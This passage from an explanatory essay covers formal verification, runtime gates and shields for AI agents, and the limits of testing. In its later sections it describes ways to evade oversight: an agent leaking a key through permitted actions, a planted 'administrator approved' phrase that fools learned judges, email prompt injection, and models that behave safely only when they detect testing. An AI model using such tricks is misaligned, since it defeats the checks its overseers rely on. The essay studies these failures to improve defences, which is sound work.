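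The proof of this result is only a few lines long and doesn't help anyone find a suitable A, but it shows where the impossibility theorems apply. No gatekeeper can do the job if O has to include every program that never deletes anything, but quickly reading the text is enough if O contains only two-line programs that load a number and return it. Engineers therefore have to decide which programs they need.

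Pérez-Acle measured how many compliant machines the crudest lists leave out, using small finite machines. The list of machines with no forbidden operation anywhere left out more than half of the safe machines with five states. For confidentiality, the list of machines that never publish anything did worse, containing 35.3 percent of the compliant machines with three states and only 10.9 percent of those with five. For the rule that a machine must answer every request, a list of machines without loops left out no compliant machines. All these machines are small enough to check exactly, so the omissions result from the crudeness of the lists, not from undecidability.

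The percentages also count programs rather than behaviors. If an archive agent never deletes anything, replacing every DELETE in its text with "stop" doesn't change its behavior, because it never reached those lines, but it does put the agent on the crudest list. For this rule, a programmer willing to edit the text can therefore use only programs on that list without giving up any behavior that follows the rule.

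The requirement to answer every request is different, because any program that lists only agents meeting it leaves out some behavior that also meets it. The proof again uses diagonalization. Suppose a program lists agents that all answer every request with a number. We can write a new agent that, on request n, runs the nth agent on the list on request n and adds 1 to its answer. The new agent also answers every request, but its answer to request n differs from the nth agent's, so no agent on the list behaves like it. Programmers therefore can't turn it into an agent on the list by rewriting its code without changing its behavior.

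### Building from approved parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; later version in *Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems that are aligned by design. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. Instead, they would start with a finite set of models and operations that have been proved aligned, and combine them to produce infinitely many systems with the same guarantee. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt.

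A system can be built so that it provably halts. A neural network consists of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Each of these finishes, so any fixed number of them finishes too. A loop can break this guarantee, as when a language model keeps producing tokens until it produces the one that ends its answer. Developers therefore limit the number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly also needs a limit on the number of calls.

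Alignment is harder to preserve when parts are combined. Suppose one operation copies a file from a private folder to a shared one, and another publishes everything in the shared folder. Each may be acceptable alone, but running the first and then the second publishes a private file. A property carries over to the whole only if each part preserves it from every state in which it holds. "Nothing private is in the shared folder" would protect the files, but the copying operation doesn't preserve it, so a designer who required this property would have to remove that operation. Finding properties that are strong enough to matter and that every part preserves is the same problem as finding an invariant. It is hard to see where to start with a neural network, since no single multiplication is aligned or misaligned.

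Melo and colleagues get their guarantee of alignment by filtering the network's outputs. They assume a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and checks whether the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects what the network produces, the system returns a default output that the judge accepts. Every output then passes, whatever the network does, as long as the network and the judge always finish and an acceptable default exists for each input. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. The judge also checks only one output at a time, so an agent could still publish the private files in two steps that each pass.

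Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if its inputs are limited too, because Rice's theorem also holds for programs that always finish. They suggest 2^80 steps as a tractable limit, but a computer running a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years to complete them.

### A weak verifier and a strong prover

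Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a verifier that can ask questions can be even weaker than one that only reads a proof. This counts against the claim by Melo and colleagues that establishing a property of any computer takes a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to check it, and so on. It also counts against Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that an AI's controller must be as complex as the AI.

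Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power asks random questions of a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a very small probability.

The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990, is a good example. Suppose an archive agent's requests consist of two bits, x and y, and it deletes a file exactly when x is 1 and y is 0. The formula

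g(x, y) = x(1 − y)

equals 1 for that request and 0 for the other three. The prover claims that the sum of g over all four requests is 1, so exactly one request leads to a deletion. The verifier wants to check this without trying them all. It uses arithmetic modulo 101, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101, and it accepts only straight-line formulas from the prover.

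1. The prover sends a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for x and checks that the results add up to the claimed total: 0 + 1 = 1.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 37. The prover's formula gives 37, so the prover now has to show that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) = 37.
3. The prover sends a formula for g(37, y), which is 37 − 37y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for y and checks the sum: 37 + 0 = 37.
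4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 5. The prover's formula gives −148, which is 54 modulo 101. The verifier calculates g(37, 5) for itself, also gets 54, and accepts.

Suppose the prover lies and claims that the total is 0, meaning that the agent never deletes anything. It can't send the formula x in step 1, because 0 + 1 isn't 0. It has to send a different straight line, which agrees with the true one for at most one of the 101 values of x. Unless the verifier picks that value, the prover has to defend another false claim in step 3. The line it sends there also agrees with the true one for at most one value of y, and if the verifier picks any other value, its calculation in step 4 exposes the lie. The chance of fooling the verifier is therefore at most 2 in 101, and a larger prime makes it as small as we like.

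The protocol saves nothing with two bits, but with 100 bits the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of g instead of checking about 10³⁰ requests. The prime must then be larger than 2^100, so that no possible nonzero number of deletions leaves a remainder of 0. The protocol reduces only the verifier's work, since the prover still has to calculate the enormous sums. The verifier also needs a formula for the agent's behavior. The protocol is also compatible with Pérez-Acle's budget theorem, which applies to a checker that must judge every program correctly without help.

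### Models that prove their answers

In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues applied this idea to learned models. They trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove each answer to a simple verifier. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. The proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, which satisfy 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side of this equation, so it must divide 6. The verifier checks the equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30, without having to find the greatest common divisor itself.

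The models gave the right answer about 99 percent of the time but could prove it less often. A model trained on examples of valid proofs convinced the verifier about 60 percent of the time. Further training, with the verifier's verdicts as the reward, raised this to about 78 percent. A model trained on proofs that included intermediate steps of the calculation convinced the verifier 96 percent of the time. The verifier accepted only correct answers, because a wrong answer cannot be proved this way.

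Most questions that people ask a language model have no such verifier. Later in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a small learned model to verify solutions to school mathematics problems, although no theorem guarantees that a learned verifier can't be fooled. They trained a larger model to write both correct solutions that the small one would accept and wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the solutions meant to be correct but worse at checking those meant to fool the verifier.

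With these methods, a verifier can be far simpler than the prover, contrary to the claim that a checker must be as complex as its subject, because it examines the evidence for a claim and ignores how the prover found it. But each proof covers only the claim in question. A model that proves all its greatest common divisor calculations correct could still delete an archive if given access to one. When a question has several correct answers, such as a request for a program that sorts a list, the model can also choose among them on grounds that a proof of correctness doesn't check.

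### What proof costs

Proofs about ordinary software have historically taken a lot of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Adapting the proofs to other processors takes more work. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, finished the last of three main security proofs for one widely used type of processor in August 2026, more than two years after the first. That last proof establishes confidentiality, meaning an application can't learn information without authorization. No general procedure can confirm confidentiality for every program that has it, but people were able to prove it for seL4 on this type of processor.

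Language models are making such proofs much less work to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that they are unusually well suited to writing proofs because a small checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

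The project started from 239 existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned each test into a claim that the test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Each claim covers more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, so testing could not have established it. The work took a few weeks.

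The seL4 proofs, which took 20 person-years, establish more than the new ones, which took a few weeks. They show that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a library proven never to crash may still return wrong results. The new proofs also apply only to the chosen entry points, and to programs that run as a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Claude changed some libraries to remove bugs before proving them safe, and it found no proof for some other tests.

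Google DeepMind went further with Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the unmodified machine code of Signal's reference software. The proofs establish, among other things, that an attacker can't impersonate a user and that earlier messages stay secret if someone later steals the keys. Nobody has to read the proofs, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works, and a mistake in those lines could make a valid proof misleading. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, see specifications and models as the new bottleneck. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) makes the related complaint that systems people call formally verified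 can still have bugs.

### From written code to learned weights

A neural network also runs on ordinary code, and people could prove that this code never crashes and always multiplies correctly. But the same code runs whatever weights someone loads into it, so the proof would hold equally for weights that make a model protect an archive and for weights that make it delete the archive.

Proofs about written code rely on its structure. Programmers divide a program into parts with separate jobs, and they usually have a reason to think each loop does what it should. A prover can turn those reasons into invariants and prove the parts one at a time. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to improve its results, and it produces no list of parts or reasons. A calculation inside a language model may affect both its grammar and its decision to delete a file. When a proof fails, a programmer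 can add a line to an eBPF program, but nobody can patch a network's weights that way. Retraining may fix the problem, but it also changes other behavior, and any proof about the old weights has to be redone.

The specifications are also harder to write. Claude could start from existing tests because everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. No comparable test exists for whether a model's advice is honest.

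Developers can avoid part of the problem by using a model to write a program and then deploying the program without the model. The model takes the place of the untrusted user in Necula's scheme, so nobody has to understand its weights as long as a small checker accepts its proof about the program. This works for tasks that a fixed program can do, but an assistant that has to respond to whatever people ask still needs to run the model.

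## What can be guaranteed by restricting an agent's actions?

A program can limit what a model does even if nobody can verify the model. Suppose the archive agent is now a large language model with no direct access to the archive. It sends each decision to a *gate*, a short program that calls the matching archive routine if the decision is KEEP or COPY. If the model sends anything else, including DELETE, the gate does nothing.

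To prove that the model never deletes a file, we have to show that the gate never calls the DELETE routine, that the model has no other route to the archive, and that the model can't alter the gate. We don't need to understand the model's weights. The proof holds for any model behind the gate, even a contrary program designed to read the gate's code and try to defy it, because the program can only send words to the gate.

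A gate can make any program obey the rule "never deletes". Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out because, as Pérez-Acle puts it, a runtime monitor changes the execution instead of classifying the program.

An agent's *action space* is the set of actions it can take through the gate. Here it contains only two actions besides doing nothing. An agent that uses software tools usually also has to supply data, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, so its action space can be enormous. A small action space makes the proof easier but the agent less useful.

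### Computing a shield

The same action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. A *shield* is a gate that checks the current situation and allows only actions after which it can still keep the agent safe.

Suppose an agent steers a robot along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. At each step it chooses LEFT, STAY or RIGHT. We compute the shield as follows:

1. **Write a model.** LEFT moves the robot one cell, or leaves it where it is if it is already at the wall in cell 1. RIGHT moves it one cell, but the floor is slippery, so it may slide one cell further. Cell 4 slopes toward cell 5, so a robot in cell 4 may slide into cell 5 whatever it does.
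2. **Mark the forbidden states.** Cell 5 is an open stairwell, so we mark it.
3. **Work backward.** We also mark every cell in which each available action could lead to a marked cell, and repeat this until nothing changes. This marks cell 4, but not cell 3, because LEFT leads safely from there to cell 2. The unmarked cells, 1 to 3, are the *winning region*, from which the shield can keep the robot safe forever.
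4. **Choose the allowed actions.** The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in the winning region.

| Cell | LEFT leads to | STAY leads to | RIGHT leads to | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | LEFT, STAY, RIGHT |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | LEFT, STAY |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 | LEFT, STAY |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 | none is safe |
| 5 | – | – | – | forbidden |

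The shield blocks RIGHT in cell 2, although the robot can't reach the stairwell from there in one step. It does so because the robot might slide to cell 4, where the shield could no longer guarantee keeping it out of the stairwell.

The proof of safety is by induction, like the proof that the counter stays even. Every cell in the winning region has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the robot in the region, so a robot that starts there stays there. The shield also restricts the agent as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if the model then allows a series of events that ends in the stairwell whatever the agent does next.

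In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield this way for a hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The tank holds 100 liters. An open valve adds 1 to 2 liters per second, users draw up to 1 liter per second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters if nobody uses any water.

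According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the model, and the best methods can handle billions of states. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the robot's destination.

### What a monitor can enforce

The corridor rule forbids a state, but many rules concern the order of events. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair the violation.

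"Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property. To enforce it, a monitor needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the program has read a file. After the program reads a file, the monitor stops it if it tries to send a message.

The response and confidentiality requirements are not safety properties. A program that hasn't answered a request might still answer it at the next step, and we can detect a leak only by comparing runs with different secrets.

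A monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce some safety properties. A violation of "nobody waits more than ten seconds" happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. The monitor can enforce a limit of ten program steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compare monitors with two other methods. A static check accepts or rejects a program before it runs. A rewriter changes the program before it runs, but must preserve the behavior of programs that already comply. The table gives an example of what each method can and can't do for arbitrary programs, if the static check must always be right.

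| Method | A rule it can enforce | A rule it can't enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Static check | The program stops within 100 steps | The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer |
| Monitor | The program never writes to that part of the disk | The program behaves as if a secret file didn't exist |
| Rewriting | The program behaves as if the secret file didn't exist | The program stops on at least one input |

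A rewriter can enforce the rule about the secret file by removing the file from every directory listing the program receives. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. The rewriter doesn't need to find out which programs would have broken the rule. The last entry assumes that the rewriter is not allowed to change which inputs a compliant program stops on.

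Hamlen and colleagues also correct earlier work that had treated Schneider's conditions as sufficient for enforcement. A monitor must also be able to intervene in time. Suppose a program signals that it has finished with a device, and the system gives the device to another program. If the first program then uses the device again, a monitor can detect the violation, but it cannot enforce the policy if nothing can take the device away from either program.

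### Rules for an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts by making *tool calls*, such as a request to send an email or transfer money. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which rules a gate can enforce when it must decide on each call before the call takes effect and nobody can undo the call afterward. The gate must stop every violation without blocking or changing anything in a run that obeys the rule.

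Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can always compute whether the next call would break it. For example, a gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total. If the limit is $500 and the agent has already sent $450, the gate allows another $50 but blocks $60. A gate can also enforce the rule that the agent sends nothing after the user withdraws permission.

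Ray's third example is a rule that the agent never emails personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The theorem covers this rule only if the gate has a source that is always right about whether a text contains personal data. In practice, the gate has to rely on a judge that makes mistakes.

The halting problem can reappear when someone checks the rules themselves, for example to find out whether they could ever block anything. Ray shows that this question is undecidable if the rules can use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, because such counters can simulate any program. The question is decidable if the rules track totals that only increase, as they do for payment limits, and each rule compares a total only with a fixed number.

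### Why "eventually" needs more than blocking

A gate cannot meet Ray's conditions for the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows a proposed payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and nobody can take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

A third option, for a monitor that can delay actions, is to hold the payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then release both. This works only if the agent can write the confirmation before the payment goes through. If the confirmation has to include a receipt number from the bank, the monitor will wait forever.

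In the corridor, a shield that only blocks dangerous actions can't ensure that the robot eventually reaches cell 1, because the agent may always choose STAY. A shield that can also move the robot can enforce a deadline. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3 and must reach cell 1 within ten steps. The shield can let the agent choose freely until the number of steps left equals the distance to cell 1, and from then on allow only LEFT. If the agent doesn't respond, the shield must move the robot.

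Without a deadline, the shield never clearly has to step in, because the agent might still reach cell 1 without help. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a weaker approach, in which the shield only keeps the goal within reach. For example, it can stop a drone from running down its battery before it reaches its destination. The drone will then arrive if its agent keeps trying every action the shield allows, but a shield against collisions doesn't need any such assumption about the agent.

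### Learning behind a shield

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may have to crash many times before it learns not to. A shield can prevent these crashes from the start.

Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) tested this on a simulated car learning to drive around a block. With a shield, the car never crashed and learned faster than a car without one, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made sure that a submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out, and the agent's performance stayed about the same. The shields for the car and for two grid worlds each took no more than two seconds to compute. These were small problems, and the researchers had suitable models of them.

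Later experiments show that an agent can earn a good reward without being safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that has to avoid lava on a slippery floor. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

A shield that allows no risk can be too strict. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment with a simulated delivery drone that the wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing off course. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a shield that allowed no risk of a crash, it took a long detour and earned less reward. With shields that allowed a crash risk of up to 3 or 5 percent over the next 20 steps, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. It learned faster and earned more reward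 with these shields than with the strict shield or no shield.

Some shields allow an action if the agent could still stay within a risk limit by being careful afterward. This doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit. The shield applies the same test again at the next step, so an agent can keep taking small risks until the total is far above the limit.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit and also leave every acceptable agent alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two corridors, each with a ledge, and the robot's probability of falling must be at most 50 percent. A robot that jumps only in the left corridor is acceptable, as is one that jumps only in the right, but one that jumps in both always falls. To leave both acceptable robots alone,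 the shield has to allow jumping in either corridor, so it also allows the robot that always falls. The shield sees only one corridor on any run, so it can't tell what the robot would have done in the other.

Designers can keep the guarantee by accepting some unnecessary interference. Heck and colleagues built shields that make this tradeoff and become more permissive as they process more records of what agents do. Their main drawback is that they may need a very large number of records.

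### Gates for language-model agents

Developers are now building such gates for language-model agents. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns an organization's written policies into rules about tool calls. Each rule either forbids a call or states what must be true before the agent can make it. The gate accepts facts only from the user's messages and the results of real tool calls. If an attacker's email persuades the agent that the user has approved a transfer, the agent's claim has no effect on the gate. Each attempt also uses up the user's approval, so the agent can't change a failed transfer and retry it without asking the user again.

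*Sapien* (2026) describes a system where a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts work. A program then checks every call the agent makes against that policy. The agent can't get an exception by arguing for one, but the guarantee is only as good as the policy, which the language model may write badly.

To enforce a rule that depends on an agent's earlier steps, such as "send nothing after reading a file", a gate must keep a record of those steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such rules can be enforced only while the agent runs. That is a fair description of an agent that can send messages and decides each step as it runs. It is too strong as a general claim, because a program with no code for sending messages obeys the rule without being monitored.

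A gate can make an agent safe by blocking almost everything, so its safety record means little without a measure of how much useful work the agent still does. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, has a language model turn the user's request into a program before anything reads untrusted text. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't change which tools the program calls, and further rules limit where each piece of data may go. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with these protections, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent.

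Ray measured the effect of gates that use a language model's judgment instead of formal rules. A small agent attempted AgentDojo tasks in 949 runs under each condition.

| Gate | Calls the gate blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict judge prevented most of the attacks but had a serious downside. The lenient judge's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Blocking a call can also lead an agent to do something worse. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was in place. A formal gate would stop every call that breaks its rules, but a blocked agent could still do something harmful that the rules allow.

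### Harm through permitted actions

A gate can block only the operations it observes. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within" the system, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. For example, a gate on an agent's email tool may miss a calendar invitation that sends the same text to every guest. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about current systems, where the gate's position determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can prevent.

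Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each acceptable. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a gate that can stop an agent from reading sensitive data and then making an unauthorized connection to the network, even if each step is allowed on its own. This works if someone has thought of the combination and the gate has a record of both steps. If one agent reads the data and another sends it a week later, a gate that checks each agent separately won't detect the combination.

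An agent can do some kinds of harm without any suspicious combination of actions. Suppose the archive agent knows a secret thousand-bit key, and an outsider can see whether it keeps or copies each file. The agent can reveal the whole key in a thousand permitted actions by choosing KEEP for each 0 and COPY for each 1. A monitor can't detect this leak from one run, because the same choices would be harmless if they were unrelated to the key.

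Free text is even harder to restrict. A gate can check an email's recipient and length exactly, but whether the contents are deceptive or dangerous depends on what they mean. Ray tried to mislead learned judges by adding a 16-token phrase that suggested an administrator had already approved the request. For 8 of 11 judges, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Engineers can avoid the problem by letting the agent choose only from a list of approved replies, but that removes much of the reason for using a language model. And if the agent gives a person bad advice, the person can act on it without going through the gate.

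If an agent may run any program it writes, Rice's theorem again means that no gate can correctly judge the behavior of every program in advance. It is better to run each program behind the same gate, so that the program's actions must pass through it too.

### When the model is wrong

A shield's safety proof applies to a model of the world, which may be wrong. If the robot in the corridor sometimes slides two extra cells instead of one, RIGHT can take it from cell 1 to cell 4, and from there it may fall down the stairs. The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false. A faulty sensor can cause the same accident by reporting that the robot is in cell 1 when it is in cell 2.

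We could use a more cautious model, in which the robot may slide up to two extra cells. The shield would then have to block RIGHT everywhere, since the robot might reach cell 4 even from cell 1. The robot would be safe, but it could never move right.

Another approach is to learn the model from experience. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses samples to estimate a range for each probability, such as how often the robot slides, then computes a shield for the worst case within those ranges. The shield is safe with high confidence and can allow more actions as the samples accumulate. But the samples must come from the environment where the robot will work. If someone polishes the floor, the estimates may no longer apply.

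### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed applying this approach to powerful AI systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

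In the corridor example, the world model describes how the robot moves and slides, the specification is that the robot never enters cell 5, and the backward computation serves as the verifier. The proposal also allows guarantees that put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

Andrew Dickson, a software engineer, objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. He argued that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. For example, a proof that a newly designed protein is harmless would need a model of everything it might do in a human body.

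Supporters of the proposal, including Nora Ammann in a 2025 reply to critics, accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, but answer that a model can be useful without being complete. It can cover a single well-defined task, and it can allow for more outcomes than are possible, as the cautious model of the corridor does. The system can also check whether events stay within what the model allows, and hand control to a simple backup when they don't.

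The reply is convincing for machines whose behavior engineers can measure, such as a valve on a water tank. It is much weaker for the protein, because a cautious model of the human body would have to classify almost any new protein as possibly harmful. A backup can also take over too late. If a robot slides from cell 1 to cell 4, the slide proves the model wrong, but by then the robot may be unable to avoid the stairs.

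By late 2026, the parts of the proposal about software had advanced further than the parts about the physical world. Ray regards current gates for language-model agents as examples of the guaranteed safe AI approach. These gates have specifications and checkers, but they mostly model tool calls and their data, and cover little of what happens after an email arrives or a payment goes through. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists as open problems how to obtain a reliable model of the world and how to keep a guarantee valid as the world changes.

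## How much can testing and inspection show about a trained model?

A gate can stop an agent from deleting files, but it can't ensure that the agent gives honest advice or chooses well among the permitted actions. That depends on the trained model, and nobody can yet prove much about how a large one behaves. People have to rely on weaker evidence from testing the model or inspecting its internal workings.

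### The rule of three

Suppose the archive agent handles 1,000 test requests without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails on a share p of all requests, its chance of passing one randomly chosen request is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent ones is

(1 − p)^n.

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1−p)^n. This is never more than e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. If p is 3/n, the limit is e^(−3), or just under 5 percent. So if the failure rate were 3/n or higher, n tests would reveal at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. This gives the *rule of three*: after n tests without a failure, we can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

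| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow at a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

Running three billion tests at one per second would take 95 years. A thousand copies of the model could finish them in about five weeks, but only if each test is that short and a program can grade it. If a task takes an agent several hours, or a person has to judge the result, even a million tests may be impractical.

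A single failure in n tests raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the model's failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If developers respond by retraining the model, they can't count the other test results toward the new limit, because those results came from a different model.

The 95 percent describes the method. Someone who applies the rule to many systems will set the limit too low for at most about 5 percent of them. It isn't the probability that this particular agent is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what we knew about the agent before the tests.

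### What the rule assumes

The tests have to be independent. If the 1,000 requests are 100 requests in ten wordings each, and the agent treats all ten wordings alike, they count as only 100 tests, and the limit rises from 0.3 percent to 3 percent. The tester also has to notice every failure. A grader that misses half of them doubles the limit to 6/n.

The test requests must also resemble those the agent will receive in use. If users ask about older files than the testers did, the failure rate in use may be much higher. It may also be higher if somebody searches for a request that makes the agent fail and then sends it repeatedly.

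Testers can reduce these problems by drawing their requests at random from real use. But this doesn't help if the agent can still tell that it is being tested. Suppose the archive agent keeps every file when the request comes from a test account and otherwise deletes one file in ten. Its failure rate is 0 in tests and 10 percent in use, and even a billion such tests would give no information about the rate in use.

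### Two models that pass the same tests

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this limit as a theorem. An *evaluation regime* is a way of testing a model that produces a finite set of interactions. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action the model might take, given the interaction so far and any signal that accompanies testing, such as a standard opening instruction or the format of the questions. A policy that reacts to such a signal is "evaluation-aware", even if the model doesn't understand what a test is.

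Two policies are *indistinguishable* under an evaluation regime if they give every possible test record the same probability. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions.
- The policies under consideration include some that can react to the signal.
- Two of these policies act identically in every tested interaction but differently in some others.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that no test of behavior in that regime can show which of those two policies the model has. The proof expresses the probability of a test record as the product of the probabilities of each evaluator action and each model response. The evaluator's part doesn't depend on the policy, and by assumption the model's part is the same for both policies. Each record therefore has the same probability under both policies, and so does any verdict based on the records.

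Suppose that before testing we think a model has an 80 percent chance of being careful everywhere, a 15 percent chance of being careless everywhere, and a 5 percent chance of being careful only in tests. A long series of clean tests nearly rules out "careless everywhere". Clean results are equally likely under the other two possibilities, so the ratio between them stays at 16 to 1. The chance that the model is careful everywhere rises to about 94 percent, and the chance that it is careful only in tests to about 6 percent. Further tests of the same kind won't change these figures.

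The theorem depends mainly on the third assumption. The proof doesn't need the second, because two policies can differ in untested interactions without reacting to any signal, as in Agarwal's statistical barrier. But the signal explains why random testing can fail, since a model that reacts to it can behave differently in exactly the cases that tests never include. Without a signal, the differences would appear as often in tests drawn from real use as they do for users, and the rule of three would apply.

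### How much a signal allows

A model can react only to what it sees. If nothing it sees differs between tests and use, its behavior can't differ either. Santos-Grueiro extends this to weak signals. Let V be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any type of action. If tests and use are equally likely, then

V ≤ √(2I),

where I is the amount of information that everything the model sees gives about whether it is in a test, measured with natural logarithms. For example, if the best possible guess from these clues is right 55 percent of the time, I can be about 0.005 and V is at most about 0.1. A model that never fails in tests could then fail in use up to 10 percent of the time.

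This bound is useful for common failures but poor for rare ones. To keep V below one in a billion, tests would have to be so realistic that the best guess about whether a request was a test was right no more than 50.00000005 percent of the time. The bound easily allows for a model that misbehaves only when it reads a certain password, which appears in one real request in a million and in no test, if the tests are otherwise only roughly realistic.

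A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows a much stronger signal. An agent has to cross a grid containing lava. The bridge always has guardrails around it in the test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path if it sees enough guardrails and a risky shortcut if it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In use, the rates were 0.024 percent and 48 percent.

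Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. On new prompts it chose the intended label every time. This shows that a language model can learn such a policy, in this case from only about 1,500 examples. Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence that ordinary training won't reliably exclude such policies. But the training rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would develop such a policy by itself.

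The switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions in 2,880 ways without changing their meaning, the model printed the intended label in only 15.9 percent of cases and the deployment label only once. It usually printed no valid label. A tester who varied the wording would have seen that something was wrong. More capable models may recognize tests from many clues at once, in which case varying one clue would reveal much less.

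### When the checker can read the weights

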